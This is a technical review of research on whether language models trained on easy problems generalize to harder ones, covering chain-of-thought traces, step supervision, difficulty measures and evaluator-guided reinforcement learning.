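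A natural task shows a hint of the same pattern. The model Goedel-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check, and some steps split the proof into two parts. Of the proofs with such a split that were used to fine-tune the model, 35% had the longer part second. After reinforcement learning, the share was 29% in the model's own proofs of the same statements. The model from before reinforcement learning was not available for comparison, so the change could have other causes.

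### When a model abandons a good method

A model can also fail on hard instances because it stops using a method it learned on easy ones. Pang and Wang (2026) observed this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. In their task, the model receives an output and the code of a short function that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find several inputs that produce that output.

For example, a function might replace each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, wrapping around from the last digit to the first. To get 22 from a two-digit input, the digits have to differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work. A model that reasons this way is using derivation. It could instead use enumeration, guessing whole strings and checking each one, but a six-digit input has a million possibilities.

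Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems that each had an output of four to six digits and asked for two inputs. On new functions of the same difficulty, the model solved about 90% of the problems and used derivation in 85% of its responses. On three of four harder test sets, it used derivation less than half the time. In many responses, it enumerated digits until it reached the token limit.

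Accuracy was about 5% on the hardest set, which used functions whose outputs differ in length from their inputs. In training the two lengths were always equal, so this set changes the type of function as well as the difficulty, and the failure could come partly from the new type. Accuracy stayed above 80% on the mildest set, which only required more inputs.

The solution was to add training problems that were further from the test. Half of the new training set used functions for which every output has exactly one possible input. On the hardest set, averaged over three runs, the new mixture had a large effect:

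| Training problems | Responses using derivation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several solutions only | 48.3% | 5.3% |
| Half with one solution | 93.3% | 21.7% |

Both models were about equally accurate at the training difficulty, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. Adding more functions with several solutions did not have this effect, which makes variety alone an unlikely explanation.

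Pang and Wang explain the result in terms of how much each step narrows the search. If Y is the number of possible inputs and Y* the number of correct ones, finding a solution takes

log₂(Y / Y*) bits of information

Identifying the only correct six-digit input takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, of information. Working out one digit provides 3.3 bits, while ruling out one wrong guess provides about a millionth of a bit. When many inputs are correct, guessing succeeds more often and training sometimes rewards it, so working out the input has a clearer advantage when only one is correct.

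They also show mathematically that a reward for the final answer gives each token credit, on average, for how much it raises the chance of success. Training can therefore favor an efficient method without anyone grading the steps. But this credit applies only to the training instances, so it does not guarantee that the model will use the same method on harder ones.

The model trained on both kinds of problem used the right method, derivation, in more than nine out of ten responses on the hardest set but still got most problems wrong. When three quarters of the training problems had a single solution, models used derivation even more often but were less accurate than with an even mix. They made more calculation errors and sometimes gave fewer inputs than the problem required.

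### ScaleLogic's effect on natural benchmarks

Training on generated logic can improve performance on natural tasks, but the gain depends on the logic used. ScaleLogic tested its models on eight sets of human-written mathematics and science questions. Qwen3-4B averaged 49.4% before this training. Training on if-then rules alone raised the average to about 52%, where it leveled off. Training on the richest logic, with proofs up to depth 14, raised it to 60.1%, a gain of 10.66 points over the starting average.

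The richest logic also took the most training, so the researchers compared models after about 100 steps each. The richest logic still produced a larger gain, 6.3 points compared with 2.3 for if-then rules. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the richest logic improved by 9.6 points.

The improvement was uneven. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, average accuracy doubled from 21.7% to 43.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 42.6% to 48.2%, but the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts fell from 76.3% to 72.2%. Training seems to have made the model more consistent on the science questions without increasing the number it could answer.

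Part of the gain may come from the model learning to write longer responses in general. In one run with the richest logic, the average response grew from 1,700 tokens to 5,600 during training. To check whether the gain depended on solving the problems, the researchers repeated this run with rewards given at random or only for the right format. Neither version improved the benchmark average. But both also made responses shorter, so these tests can't separate the effect of better logic from that of longer reasoning.

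The researchers also fine-tuned the model on complete, correct proofs of the same problems. This version solved 97.3% of new ScaleLogic problems, compared with 90.3% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. But its average on the natural benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%. The fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high, which may account for some of the drop.

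## Whether supervising the intermediate steps improves transfer

A model trained on complete ScaleLogic proofs solved more new problems than one rewarded only for correct answers. The comparison doesn't show whether the proofs would also have helped with problems deeper than any in training. If they would, people could make easy problems more useful for training by writing full solutions instead of just the answers.

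Researchers supervise intermediate steps in several ways:

- They can train a model on written steps, so that it learns to reproduce a correct reasoning trace followed by the answer.
- They can let the model write its own steps and reward each one, instead of rewarding only the final answer.
- They can have the model reason in hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network, and train these to encode the steps of a written solution.

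Papers use "process supervision" for both rewarded steps and hidden steps, but a result about one may not hold for the other. Most of the evidence on harder problems is about written steps.

### How errors add up over many steps

Written steps could improve transfer by turning a hard problem into a series of easy ones. A model that can reverse a string and can double its symbols might do one after the other, even if it never practiced the combination. A model that has to answer immediately would need to learn the combined rule. But every extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and a long trace contains positions and distances that short training traces do not.

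If a model makes its errors independently and never corrects them, the calculation is the same as for borderline columns in addition. With an accuracy of p per step, it solves a problem of n steps with probability

p^n

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula p^n makes the strong assumption that errors at different steps are independent. If a model makes all its errors on a few confusing problems, it solves more problems than p^n predicts, because several errors in one solution still cause only one failure. A model that corrects its own mistakes also does better than predicted. The formula is too optimistic if p falls as the trace gets longer.

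A weaker guarantee holds even if errors at different steps are not independent. The probability of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the error probabilities for each step, so accuracy is at least 1 − n(1 − p). For p = 99%, this lower bound is 90% at ten steps and zero at 100.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) proves a similar bound for language models. The expected loss on the whole problem is at most the sum of the expected losses on its steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of tokens per step but not on the number of steps. The model has to train on the kinds of step that the hard problem's solution contains, but not on any complete solution. The bound gets an extra term for each mismatch between the training steps and those in the hard problem.

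### Chains of string operations

Liang and colleagues also ran an easy-to-hard experiment in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations reverse the string, swap certain letters, double every letter, remove consecutive repeats, or move the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,666 three-step problems, either with a trace that gives the string after each operation or with the final string alone. The last column is the per-step accuracy that would produce the trace model's results under the p^n formula.

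| Steps in the test problem | Trained on traces | Trained on answers only | Implied accuracy per step with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 75.9% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 30.2% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 11.0% | 98.3% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 5.1% | 97.5% |

Traces clearly improved transfer here, but accumulating errors explain only a small part of the remaining decline. If the model had kept the 99.8% per-step accuracy it had on three-step problems, it would have solved 98% of nine-step problems. Individual steps must have become harder in longer problems, perhaps because the trace was longer than in training. The strings may have been longer too, since each doubling operation doubles their length.

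Practicing the operations one at a time was much less effective. A model trained only on single-step problems, with about the same total number of steps, solved 22.3% of nine-step problems, even though it had seen every operation. Adding some five-step problems to the three-step ones, while keeping the total number of steps about the same, raised nine-step accuracy to 90.4%.

However, the model didn't need to practice every operation as part of a chain. In another experiment, one operation appeared only in single-step training problems, while the other four also appeared in chains of three and five. Accuracy on nine-step problems ranged from 67% to 87%, depending on the operation.

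The content of the steps also affects transfer. The standard trace repeats the current string and lists the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed this information, average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems and from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step ones. A trace format that works on easy problems can therefore transfer poorly to harder ones.

Occasional mistakes in the training traces did little harm. In one test, the researchers corrupted 20% of the steps by altering or deleting two of the four items in each. Accuracy on seven-step problems was 90.7%, compared with 88.9% for clean data, a difference well within the variation between runs. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, corrupting one step in half of the training solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 79.2% to 75.7%. This is encouraging for step supervision by people, who will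 make some errors, but the errors in these tests were random, and a model might learn a mistake that annotators make consistently.

### Longer proofs in propositional logic

Early work, such as *Show Your Work* (Nye and colleagues, 2021), called written steps a scratchpad. By 2022, researchers were studying how these steps affect performance on longer problems. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) cites *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil and colleagues, 2022) among the papers behind the view that written steps help, but its own results are mixed.

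Tong and colleagues generated PITA, a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "if-then". The model has to decide whether each statement is true. To produce a trace for each statement, a program searches for a proof in a fixed order and records every move, including dead ends. For a false statement, the trace ends when the program has tried every option. The traces are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

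The dataset has four parts, or splits:

- The full split allows all the connecting words and contains every statement up to a certain size.
- The implication split uses only "if-then".
- The "or" split asks whether an item appears in a list, as in "if p, then q or r or p".
- The pigeonhole split gives the holes that each pigeon may occupy and asks whether two pigeons must share one. For example, if pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or 3 and pigeon 2 is in hole 3, they don't have to share, because pigeon 1 could be in hole 1.

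Depth is the number of different states the proof search passes through, and breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. The full and implication splits are broad and relatively shallow. The other two are narrow, and the pigeonhole split is by far the deepest.

For each split, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. One group of models learned to write the trace and then the answer, and the other learned to answer immediately. A response counted as wrong if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without an answer. Both groups did well on new statements with familiar proof lengths, so the differences below come from transfer. The table gives results for a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters, or 7 billion on the pigeonhole split. Balanced accuracy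 is the average of the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones. For trace models it is a range, because the saved results did not include the correct answers for unfinished responses.

| Split | Answer only | Trace | Unfinished traces | Balanced, answer only | Balanced, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% | 79.7% | 87.9–88.9% |
| Implication | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% | 59.1% | 66.6–69.6% |
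| "Or" | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 96.2–97.1% |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% | 90.5% | 33.8–59.4% |

Traces helped on the two broad splits and hurt on the two narrow ones. Tong and colleagues report a gap of up to 50 percentage points on the pigeonhole split, and the averages in the table differ by 47. Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern.

The size of these gaps depends heavily on a change in the surface distribution. In the implication split, 99.0% of the training statements are true, compared with 14.3% of the test statements. A model that always answered "false" would have scored about 86% on the test, beating both models in the table. Balanced accuracy corrects for this and shrinks the advantage of traces on that split from 42 points to between 7.5 and 10.5. The direction of the result stays the same on all four splits.

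### Why traces did worse on the pigeonhole split

Unfinished traces account for about 78% of the trace model's errors on the pigeonhole split. They probably don't fully explain why it was less accurate than the answer-only model, since only about 72% of its finished responses were right. If the trace model had switched to an immediate answer whenever its trace ran out of room, and those answers had matched the answer-only model's average accuracy of 83.4%, its overall accuracy would have been about 78%, which is much closer to that average but still below it.

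The answer-only model may also have had an easier task than the proof lengths suggest. Tong and colleagues built the 51,000 pigeonhole statements from only 36 combinations of pigeons, holes and conditions, by placing brackets in every possible way. The brackets can change the length of the proof search but not the answer. If the same combination appeared on both sides of the length cutoff, a model could have memorized its answer during training and reused it on the test. A better test would keep some combinations out of training altogether.

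The "or" split has a related problem. A transformer can check whether an item is in a list with a single attention lookup, while the proof search works through the list bracket by bracket. Depth in PITA therefore measures the length of one method, which can be much greater than the reasoning depth the answer requires. On such a problem, a model that writes out the trace does more computation than it needs to.

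These results are still a useful warning, because a developer may not know in advance whether a problem has a quick solution. But they don't establish that traces fail on deep problems in general. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of depth and breadth from the effects of vocabulary, grammar and prompt length, which also differ between the splits.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether traces helped on the broad splits because they gave the model more to learn from or because the model wrote them out during the test. They made two copies of a model already trained on traces, then kept training one on traces and trained the other to answer immediately. The first copy reached 82% on the full split and 57% on the implication split, while the second reached 69% and 30%. Much of the benefit therefore came from writing the steps before answering.

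### A trace that turns far pairs into near ones

Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a task simple enough to analyze mathematically. Symbols form several separate chains, such as P→Q→R→S→T, and the model has to decide whether one symbol leads to another. Training uses pairs close together, such as P and Q, and the test uses pairs further apart, such as P and T. Before answering, the trace model lists all the other symbols in the second symbol's chain. The network has one layer and no position encoding.

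The answer-only model's accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly in proportion to 1/B² as the number of chains, B, increased, while the trace model's accuracy stayed high. But longer chains were harder for the trace model to learn. Without a trace, the longest learnable chain grew in proportion to the network's width, meaning how many numbers represent each symbol. With a trace, it grew only in proportion to the square root of the width. A longer trace spreads the relevant information over more symbols, which makes that information harder to pick out.

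Transfer is perfect because this network effectively ignores the order of the symbols it reads. For both the near training pair, P and Q, and the far test pair, P and T, it reads P and every symbol in the chain. Only the order differs, so what it learned about the near pair carries over to the far one.

The trace works so well because it removes the difference between easy and hard instances, which few real traces could do. The task is also unusually forgiving because every pair with a negative answer comes from two different chains, so the model never has to distinguish "P leads to T" from "T leads to P". A trace that stopped as soon as it found the first symbol did much worse. Tong and colleagues do not claim that this analysis explains the pigeonhole results, where the main failure was traces that never ended.

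### How far a learned step can carry

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a one-layer transformer without position encodings on tasks that require tracking a changing state. Each instance gives a starting state and a list of actions, and the trace records the state after each action. The model trains on short lists, and how far it generalizes to longer ones depends on the actions.

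Suppose the state is the position of a dial with six settings, and each action turns the dial by some amount. For any two settings, exactly one action turns the dial from the first to the second. For actions of this kind, the network generalizes from lists of constant length to much longer ones, whose length grows as a power of the maximum in the theory.

The proof gives generalization only to a constant multiple of the training length when each action rearranges five objects and the state is the position of one of them. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 move an object from the first position to the third. The network has to find the next action in the list, and other actions interfere more when many of them have the same effect on the current state. Experiments with both kinds of action agreed with the theory. ScaleLogic models showed a similar limit, falling to chance accuracy at about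 three times their training depth, although they learned from rewards instead of supplied steps.

Huang and colleagues also prove that self-training can extend the length of problems a model can solve. In each round, the model writes traces for problems twice as long as those it was trained on, and training on those traces prepares it for the next doubling. Five rounds would multiply the length by 32, and people would need to supply steps only for the shortest problems. This works in the theory because each model can already solve problems of twice its training length. If it made many mistakes at that length, the next round would train on them.

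### Correct steps with wrong answers

The final step may still be hard even when the trace leading to it is correct. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities and on questions that combine several facts. The training data included every individual fact, but the test questions used entities that had never appeared in a combined question. The test questions were no more complex than the training ones, so they measure transfer to new content rather than to harder problems.

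| Task | Answer, trained on traces | Answer, trained on answers only | Trace correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three values | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Sort three entities by a value | 92% | 18% | 99% |
| Follow two relations in a row | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% | 93% |

The sorting scores give partial credit for each entity in the right place. Traces made the largest difference when the model had to follow one relation to an entity and then a second relation from there. They hardly helped when the model had to find the one entity that met two conditions, even though it usually wrote the intermediate steps correctly. Getting from a correct trace to the answer was apparently too hard. A more detailed trace might have solved this, but it would have been longer.

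Models can also give correct answers with faulty steps. Tong and colleagues checked 100 responses per split from models with 7 billion parameters. On the implication split, 59 responses had the right answer, but only 23 of those also had a correct trace that Lean accepted throughout. Pengmei and colleagues saw correct answers with missing or contradictory steps early in training, before the traces and answers agreed. A model that doesn't use its written steps to reach its answers may not benefit from them on harder problems, so researchers should score the steps and the answer separately.

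### Rewarding each step or only the answer

In reinforcement learning, outcome supervision gives one reward for a complete solution, while process supervision gives a reward for each step. Grading every step takes people much more work, but it can show where a solution went wrong. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps as the number of steps grows, which challenges the common view that it is fundamentally harder.

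In the proof, the learner estimates the step rewards from the totals. Suppose a solution with steps A and B receives a total reward of 0.8, one with steps A and C receives 0.5, and one with steps B and C receives 0.5. The only step rewards that fit are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. With more data, the learner chooses the reward function whose totals have the smallest squared error against the observed totals. It can then use any method that requires a reward for each step.

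For a new model, the error in the estimated average reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of solutions in the data, M is the number of reward functions the learner can choose from, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, as the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a given step in a given state and how often the data contain that step in that state. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions for the same guarantee.

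Earlier analyses could require coverage of whole solutions, which is much more demanding. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, it is 1,024 times as likely to produce the complete solution. The advantage of requiring coverage only of individual steps depends on different solutions passing through the same states. If a state consists of all the text so far, as it usually does for a language model, the last state belongs to only one solution, and C can be as large as the ratio for whole solutions. The guarantee is then weak for both kinds of supervision.

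The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, so it compares two ways of delivering the same reward. It does not cover a grader who marks down a wrong step in a solution that happens to reach the right answer, although catching such errors is one of the main reasons to grade steps.

The theorem doesn't guarantee easy-to-hard transfer. If hard problems lead to states that never occur in the easy data, C is infinite and the bound is useless. The result gives reason to doubt that grading steps always saves a lot of data, but it leaves open whether step rewards or outcome rewards transfer better.

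If a program can check answers, a developer can compute step rewards without human labels by letting the model finish a solution many times from each step and measuring how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's advantage is a suitable reward. The advantage is how much better the expected result is after that step than after the model's average choice at that point. Using the expected result itself can lead to a worse model, partly because a poor step from a good position can still have a high expected result. Step labels can also train a separate evaluator, as in the work on competition mathematics in the next section.

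### Steps in hidden states

Hidden steps could avoid some of the problems of long traces, because a few lists of numbers can replace many words. But people can't write down the correct numbers. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to train hidden steps, using GPT-2 and an enlarged version of GSM8K.

| Training method | Accuracy |
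|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 18.7% |
| Hidden steps, trained on the answer only | 18.3% |
| Hidden steps that predict the remaining written steps | 31.2% |
| The same, with each hidden step close to an average of the words in the written step | 23.2% |
| The same prediction task, with a decoder that recovers each written step | 39.1% |
| Written trace | 43.1% |

Extra hidden steps did not help when the network learned from the answer alone. The training signal reached mainly the first hidden step and was very weak for the later ones. The successful methods began with a complete written solution and replaced its steps with hidden ones, starting with the first. At every stage, the hidden steps had to contain enough information for the network to predict the remaining written steps.

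This alone achieved about half of the improvement from written traces. Adding a decoder, a second network that reconstructs the text of each step from its hidden state, raised that share to 84% when each step had two lists of numbers. With one list per step, accuracy was 34.9%. Forcing the hidden states to resemble an average of the words was harmful, probably because an average loses much of a step's meaning.

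Errors still accumulated. When Chen and colleagues trained another network to recover the written steps from the finished models' hidden states, it was less accurate on later steps for every training method. Their main experiments did not test transfer to harder problems. Shorter reasoning would be an advantage on harder problems, but a model that had learned to use six hidden steps might not be able to use twelve effectively.

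### When steps are likely to help

Written steps are most useful for problems that the network cannot solve in a single pass. If it can, writing out the steps mainly adds chances for error, so a study of step supervision needs an answer-only model for comparison. Transfer also requires that the steps of a hard problem resemble those of the easy ones and that the trace contain whatever the next step depends on. A sensible format does not guarantee this, since the graph-search transformers wrote out their search and still struggled with larger graphs.

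A model can also fail because it reaches the token limit before finishing its trace, so researchers should report unfinished traces separately from wrong answers and check whether the correct trace would fit within the limit.

When accuracy falls on longer problems, the nth root of accuracy on n-step problems gives a rough estimate of accuracy per step. If this estimate stays constant as n grows, the model is applying the same skill for longer, and making each step more reliable should help it solve longer problems. If the estimate falls, something about longer problems is making the individual steps harder. In that case, training on slightly longer problems may help more than perfecting performance on short ones, provided that people can still write or check the solutions.

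## What difficulty means in natural tasks, and how transfer looks there

Researchers who study transfer on natural tasks, such as exam questions, have to estimate difficulty because they don't have a known number of steps for each problem, as they would for generated chains of string operations. Their estimates often rank the same questions differently. This partly explains why one study finds easy training data nearly as good as hard data, while another finds that the benefits of easy data fade quickly as the test gets harder.

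### Measuring difficulty without a generator

Hase and colleagues define hard problems as ones that people struggle to label correctly, for example because they require specialist training, take a long time, or leave experts unsure of the answer. They used seven measures of these properties, although no dataset had all seven.

| Measure | Basis | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| School level | Grade or course | Grades 3–5, or high school | Grade 8, or college |
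| Expert rating | Scale from 1 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cognitive skill | Scale from remembering (1) to evaluating (5) | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Number of steps | Solutions written by people | 2–3 | 6–11 |
| Question length | Words | Lowest 30% | Highest 30% |
| Answer length | Characters | Lowest 30% | Highest 30% |
| Model loss | Probability that smaller models give the right answer | Lowest 30% | Highest 30% |

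The step counts in the table are for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Model loss is based on the average probability that four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave to the correct answer, in most cases after training on between 5 and 900 examples. A lower probability means a higher loss and a harder question. The smaller models stand in for people who cannot label the problems they want a stronger model to solve.

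Kordi and colleagues used item response theory, which test designers developed to put students and exam questions on a single scale. They treated language models as the students. In the one-parameter version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. On a question with a difficulty of 2, a model with an ability of 1 has a 1 / (1 + e), or 27%, chance, and a model with an ability of 3 has a 73% chance.

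Kordi and colleagues collected models' right and wrong answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that had tested between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each dataset, and found the abilities θ and difficulties β that best fit them. When every model answers every question, this version ranks questions in the same order as the share of models that get them wrong, so a question counts as hard if models usually miss it, whatever the reason.

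The ranking hardly changed when Kordi and colleagues used only a random quarter of the models, and newer models not on the leaderboard also did worse on the questions it rated harder. More elaborate versions of the theory, which allow for guessing or for questions that even the best models sometimes miss, gave stranger results. One put questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale.

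Other researchers measure difficulty by how much a model writes. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the number of tokens left in the reasoning trace, so that difficulty could change as the model worked. Tu and colleagues also asked models to rate the remaining difficulty from 1 to 3 after each step of a level 5 MATH problem, and the average rating fell as the solution progressed. But trace length depends partly on a model's habits, because models often keep checking and exploring after they have solved a problem. Tu and colleagues developed their method for this reason.

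### How much the measures disagree

Hase and colleagues describe the correlations between their measures of difficulty as "fairly low". Accuracy still fell as questions got harder by every measure except answer length on MMLU, so almost all of the measures captured something relevant. They recommend testing transfer with several measures.

Kordi and colleagues compared the human measures with their own using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The number of steps correlated with model-based difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH.

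The MATH result probably understates how well step counts work, because the leaderboard included only level 5 problems. Those problems are all hard by human standards, which leaves little variation for step counts to explain.

A question's grade level can be a poor guide to how hard it is for models. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth of its dataset according to item response theory, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams was in the easiest tenth.

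A model with 70 billion parameters can probably answer the ball question, so the answer key or the scoring may have been at fault. Kordi and colleagues checked the hardest questions for wrong labels and found no systematic problem. On GSM8K, they found five mislabeled questions, less than 4% of the hardest group. Even so, difficulty based on model errors can partly reflect quirks of a test that have little to do with reasoning.

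### Evidence that easy data is nearly enough

Hase and colleagues' main results are for Llama-2-70B, prompted with eight or ten solved examples that are either easy or hard. The table gives the supervision gap recovered and its 95% confidence interval. The science questions come from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles.

| Dataset | Difficulty measure | Gap recovered |
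|---|---|---|
| School science | Grade | 96% ± 10 |
| School science | Expert rating | 98% ± 36 |
| School science | Cognitive skill | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU science and math | High school or college | 97% ± 59 |
| GSM8K | Number of steps | 79% ± 60 |
| StrategyQA | Number of steps | 72% ± 93 |

All the estimates are between 70% and 100%, but only those for school science are reasonably precise. For MMLU and StrategyQA, the benefit from easy examples was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08). Results on MMLU were similar for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

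Transfer weakened when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college-level questions, high school examples recovered 97% of the gap, eighth-grade examples 74%, and third-grade examples 57%. The eighth-grade and third-grade examples came from a different dataset, which covered school science, while the college questions included mathematics and computer science. The change of subject could therefore explain some of the drop from 97%.

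Easy data can even be the better choice when hard data costs more or has more errors. Hase and colleagues tested this by training small classifiers on the internal states of Llama-2-70B. When they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not for the same budget. When they assumed that hard data has twice the error rate of easy data, easy data was better on MMLU once its error rate reached 10%.

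### Evidence that transfer is limited

Kordi and colleagues divided each of six datasets into ten equal bins by model-based difficulty. They took seven instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each bin, and tested that copy on the other nine bins.

Models improved most on bins close to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighboring bins, but its performance dropped quickly from the middle of the scale onward. When the training and test bins differed greatly in difficulty, fine-tuning sometimes made a model less accurate. Training on hard data did not reliably help with easy questions either. On BBH, a set of tasks chosen because they were difficult for language models, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on the easier ones.

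Transfer varied by dataset and model. Training on any bin of the school science questions made almost no difference to performance on any other bin. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well and the Llama models hardly at all. Step counts agreed best with model-based difficulty on GSM8K, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues.

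### Why the two studies differ

The two studies measure transfer against different baselines. Hase and colleagues report how much of the supervision gap is recovered. Kordi and colleagues report only the change from the untrained model, and they leave out the result of training and testing on the same bin. Kordi and colleagues' method therefore shows no transfer on questions where no training data improves the model, even though there was no supervision gap to recover. The school science results may be an example.

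The two studies also started with different kinds of models. Hase and colleagues mainly used models with no instruction training, which often perform below their ability when asked a question directly. On all of GSM8K, Llama-2-70B solved 4.8% of the problems without examples and 56.2% with eight. Eight examples cannot teach a model arithmetic, so most of this improvement must come from getting the model to use what it had already learned. Easy examples may do this as well as hard ones. The models in Kordi and colleagues' study had already been trained to answer questions, so they had less unused ability for easy data to bring out.

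Hase and colleagues agree that training brings out existing knowledge, but they argue that it does more than teach the answer format. For MMLU and StrategyQA, they tried prompts whose examples were trivial questions in the right format. Accuracy on hard questions depended on the examples' difficulty, even though the format stayed the same. They did not report this test for GSM8K, where the improvement over the untrained model was largest.

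Coarse groups and a weak measure could also make transfer look easier than it is. Suppose a human measure and model-based difficulty both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. The easiest and hardest 30% by the human measure then differ by only about 0.7 standard deviations in model-based difficulty. Kordi and colleagues' largest gap, between the easiest and hardest tenths by model-based difficulty, would be about 3.5 standard deviations, or around five times as wide. About two thirds of that gap would remain if they had used the easiest and hardest 30% instead, so in this example the choice of measure matters more than the number of groups.

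The model-based measure still doesn't suit every purpose. If the aim is to avoid labeling problems that people find hard, the relevant measure is human difficulty, and it may not matter that some of those problems are easy for models.

Neither study could rule out that pretraining included test questions, and this contamination could push their results in opposite directions. If a model has memorized the answers to hard questions, easy examples may be enough to make it produce them, which would inflate the gap recovered. Under item response theory, questions that many models have memorized would be placed in the easier bins. The hard bins would then contain more questions the models had not seen, so the difficulty scale would partly measure familiarity.

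Part of the apparent failure to transfer in Kordi and colleagues' study may also come from damage caused by fine-tuning or from the models failing to learn the training bin. Unlike prompting, their fine-tuning updated every weight, in five passes over a small set of data. Their bins ranged from about 1,200 questions on MMLU-Pro to about 76 on MuSR, a set of long stories with questions that require several steps of reasoning. They left out two other datasets, with fewer than 55 questions per bin, because the models showed little sign of learning from them.

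Fine-tuning on the answers or solutions in MATH made every model worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced the solutions with correct ones written by models. Problems that the models never solved presumably kept their original solutions. The harder bins would then contain more of the text that had lowered accuracy, which further complicates the MATH results. The tests also limited responses to 256 tokens, which may be too short for some level 5 problems.

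Applying both methods to the same models would help settle the disagreement. A researcher could use item response theory to sort questions into bins by difficulty, hold back part of each bin for testing, and calculate the supervision gap recovered for both prompting and fine-tuning.

### Evaluators trained on easier mathematics

Judging a solution is often easier than writing one, so Sun and colleagues expected that a model trained to evaluate solutions would transfer to harder problems better than one trained to generate them. They trained both on level 1 to 3 MATH problems, then used the evaluator to judge solutions to level 4 and 5 problems.

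The evaluator learns from labeled steps, labeled final answers or both. It can then help choose between many attempts at a hard problem. Majority voting picks the most common answer, while weighted voting adds up the evaluator's scores for each answer and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose three attempts give the answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Majority voting picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15 because its scores total 1.7, compared with 0.5 for 12.

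Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on the hard problems. Since the evaluator had not trained on the hard levels, this is good evidence that its judgments transferred. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test set of 500 problems from all five levels.

The generators also transferred fairly well. With one solution per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 32.2% of all test problems after ordinary fine-tuning on easy data and 35.4% after fine-tuning on data from every level. Both results are for the better of two training sets.

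Sun and colleagues then used the evaluator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The table gives the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models. Training for the last row adds the evaluator's rewards and includes hard questions without their answers.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions from all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |
| Solutions from levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% |
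| The same, then rewards for correct answers on levels 1–3 | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| The same, with the evaluator and questions from all levels | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The last model solved 34.0% of the test overall, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on every level. The overall scores imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard. By that estimate, reinforcement learning with the evaluator raised the number of hard problems solved from about 39 to 42 and the number of easy ones from about 105 to 128, so most of the improvement was on easy problems. Rewarding correct answers to easy problems alone had already brought the hard total to 40.

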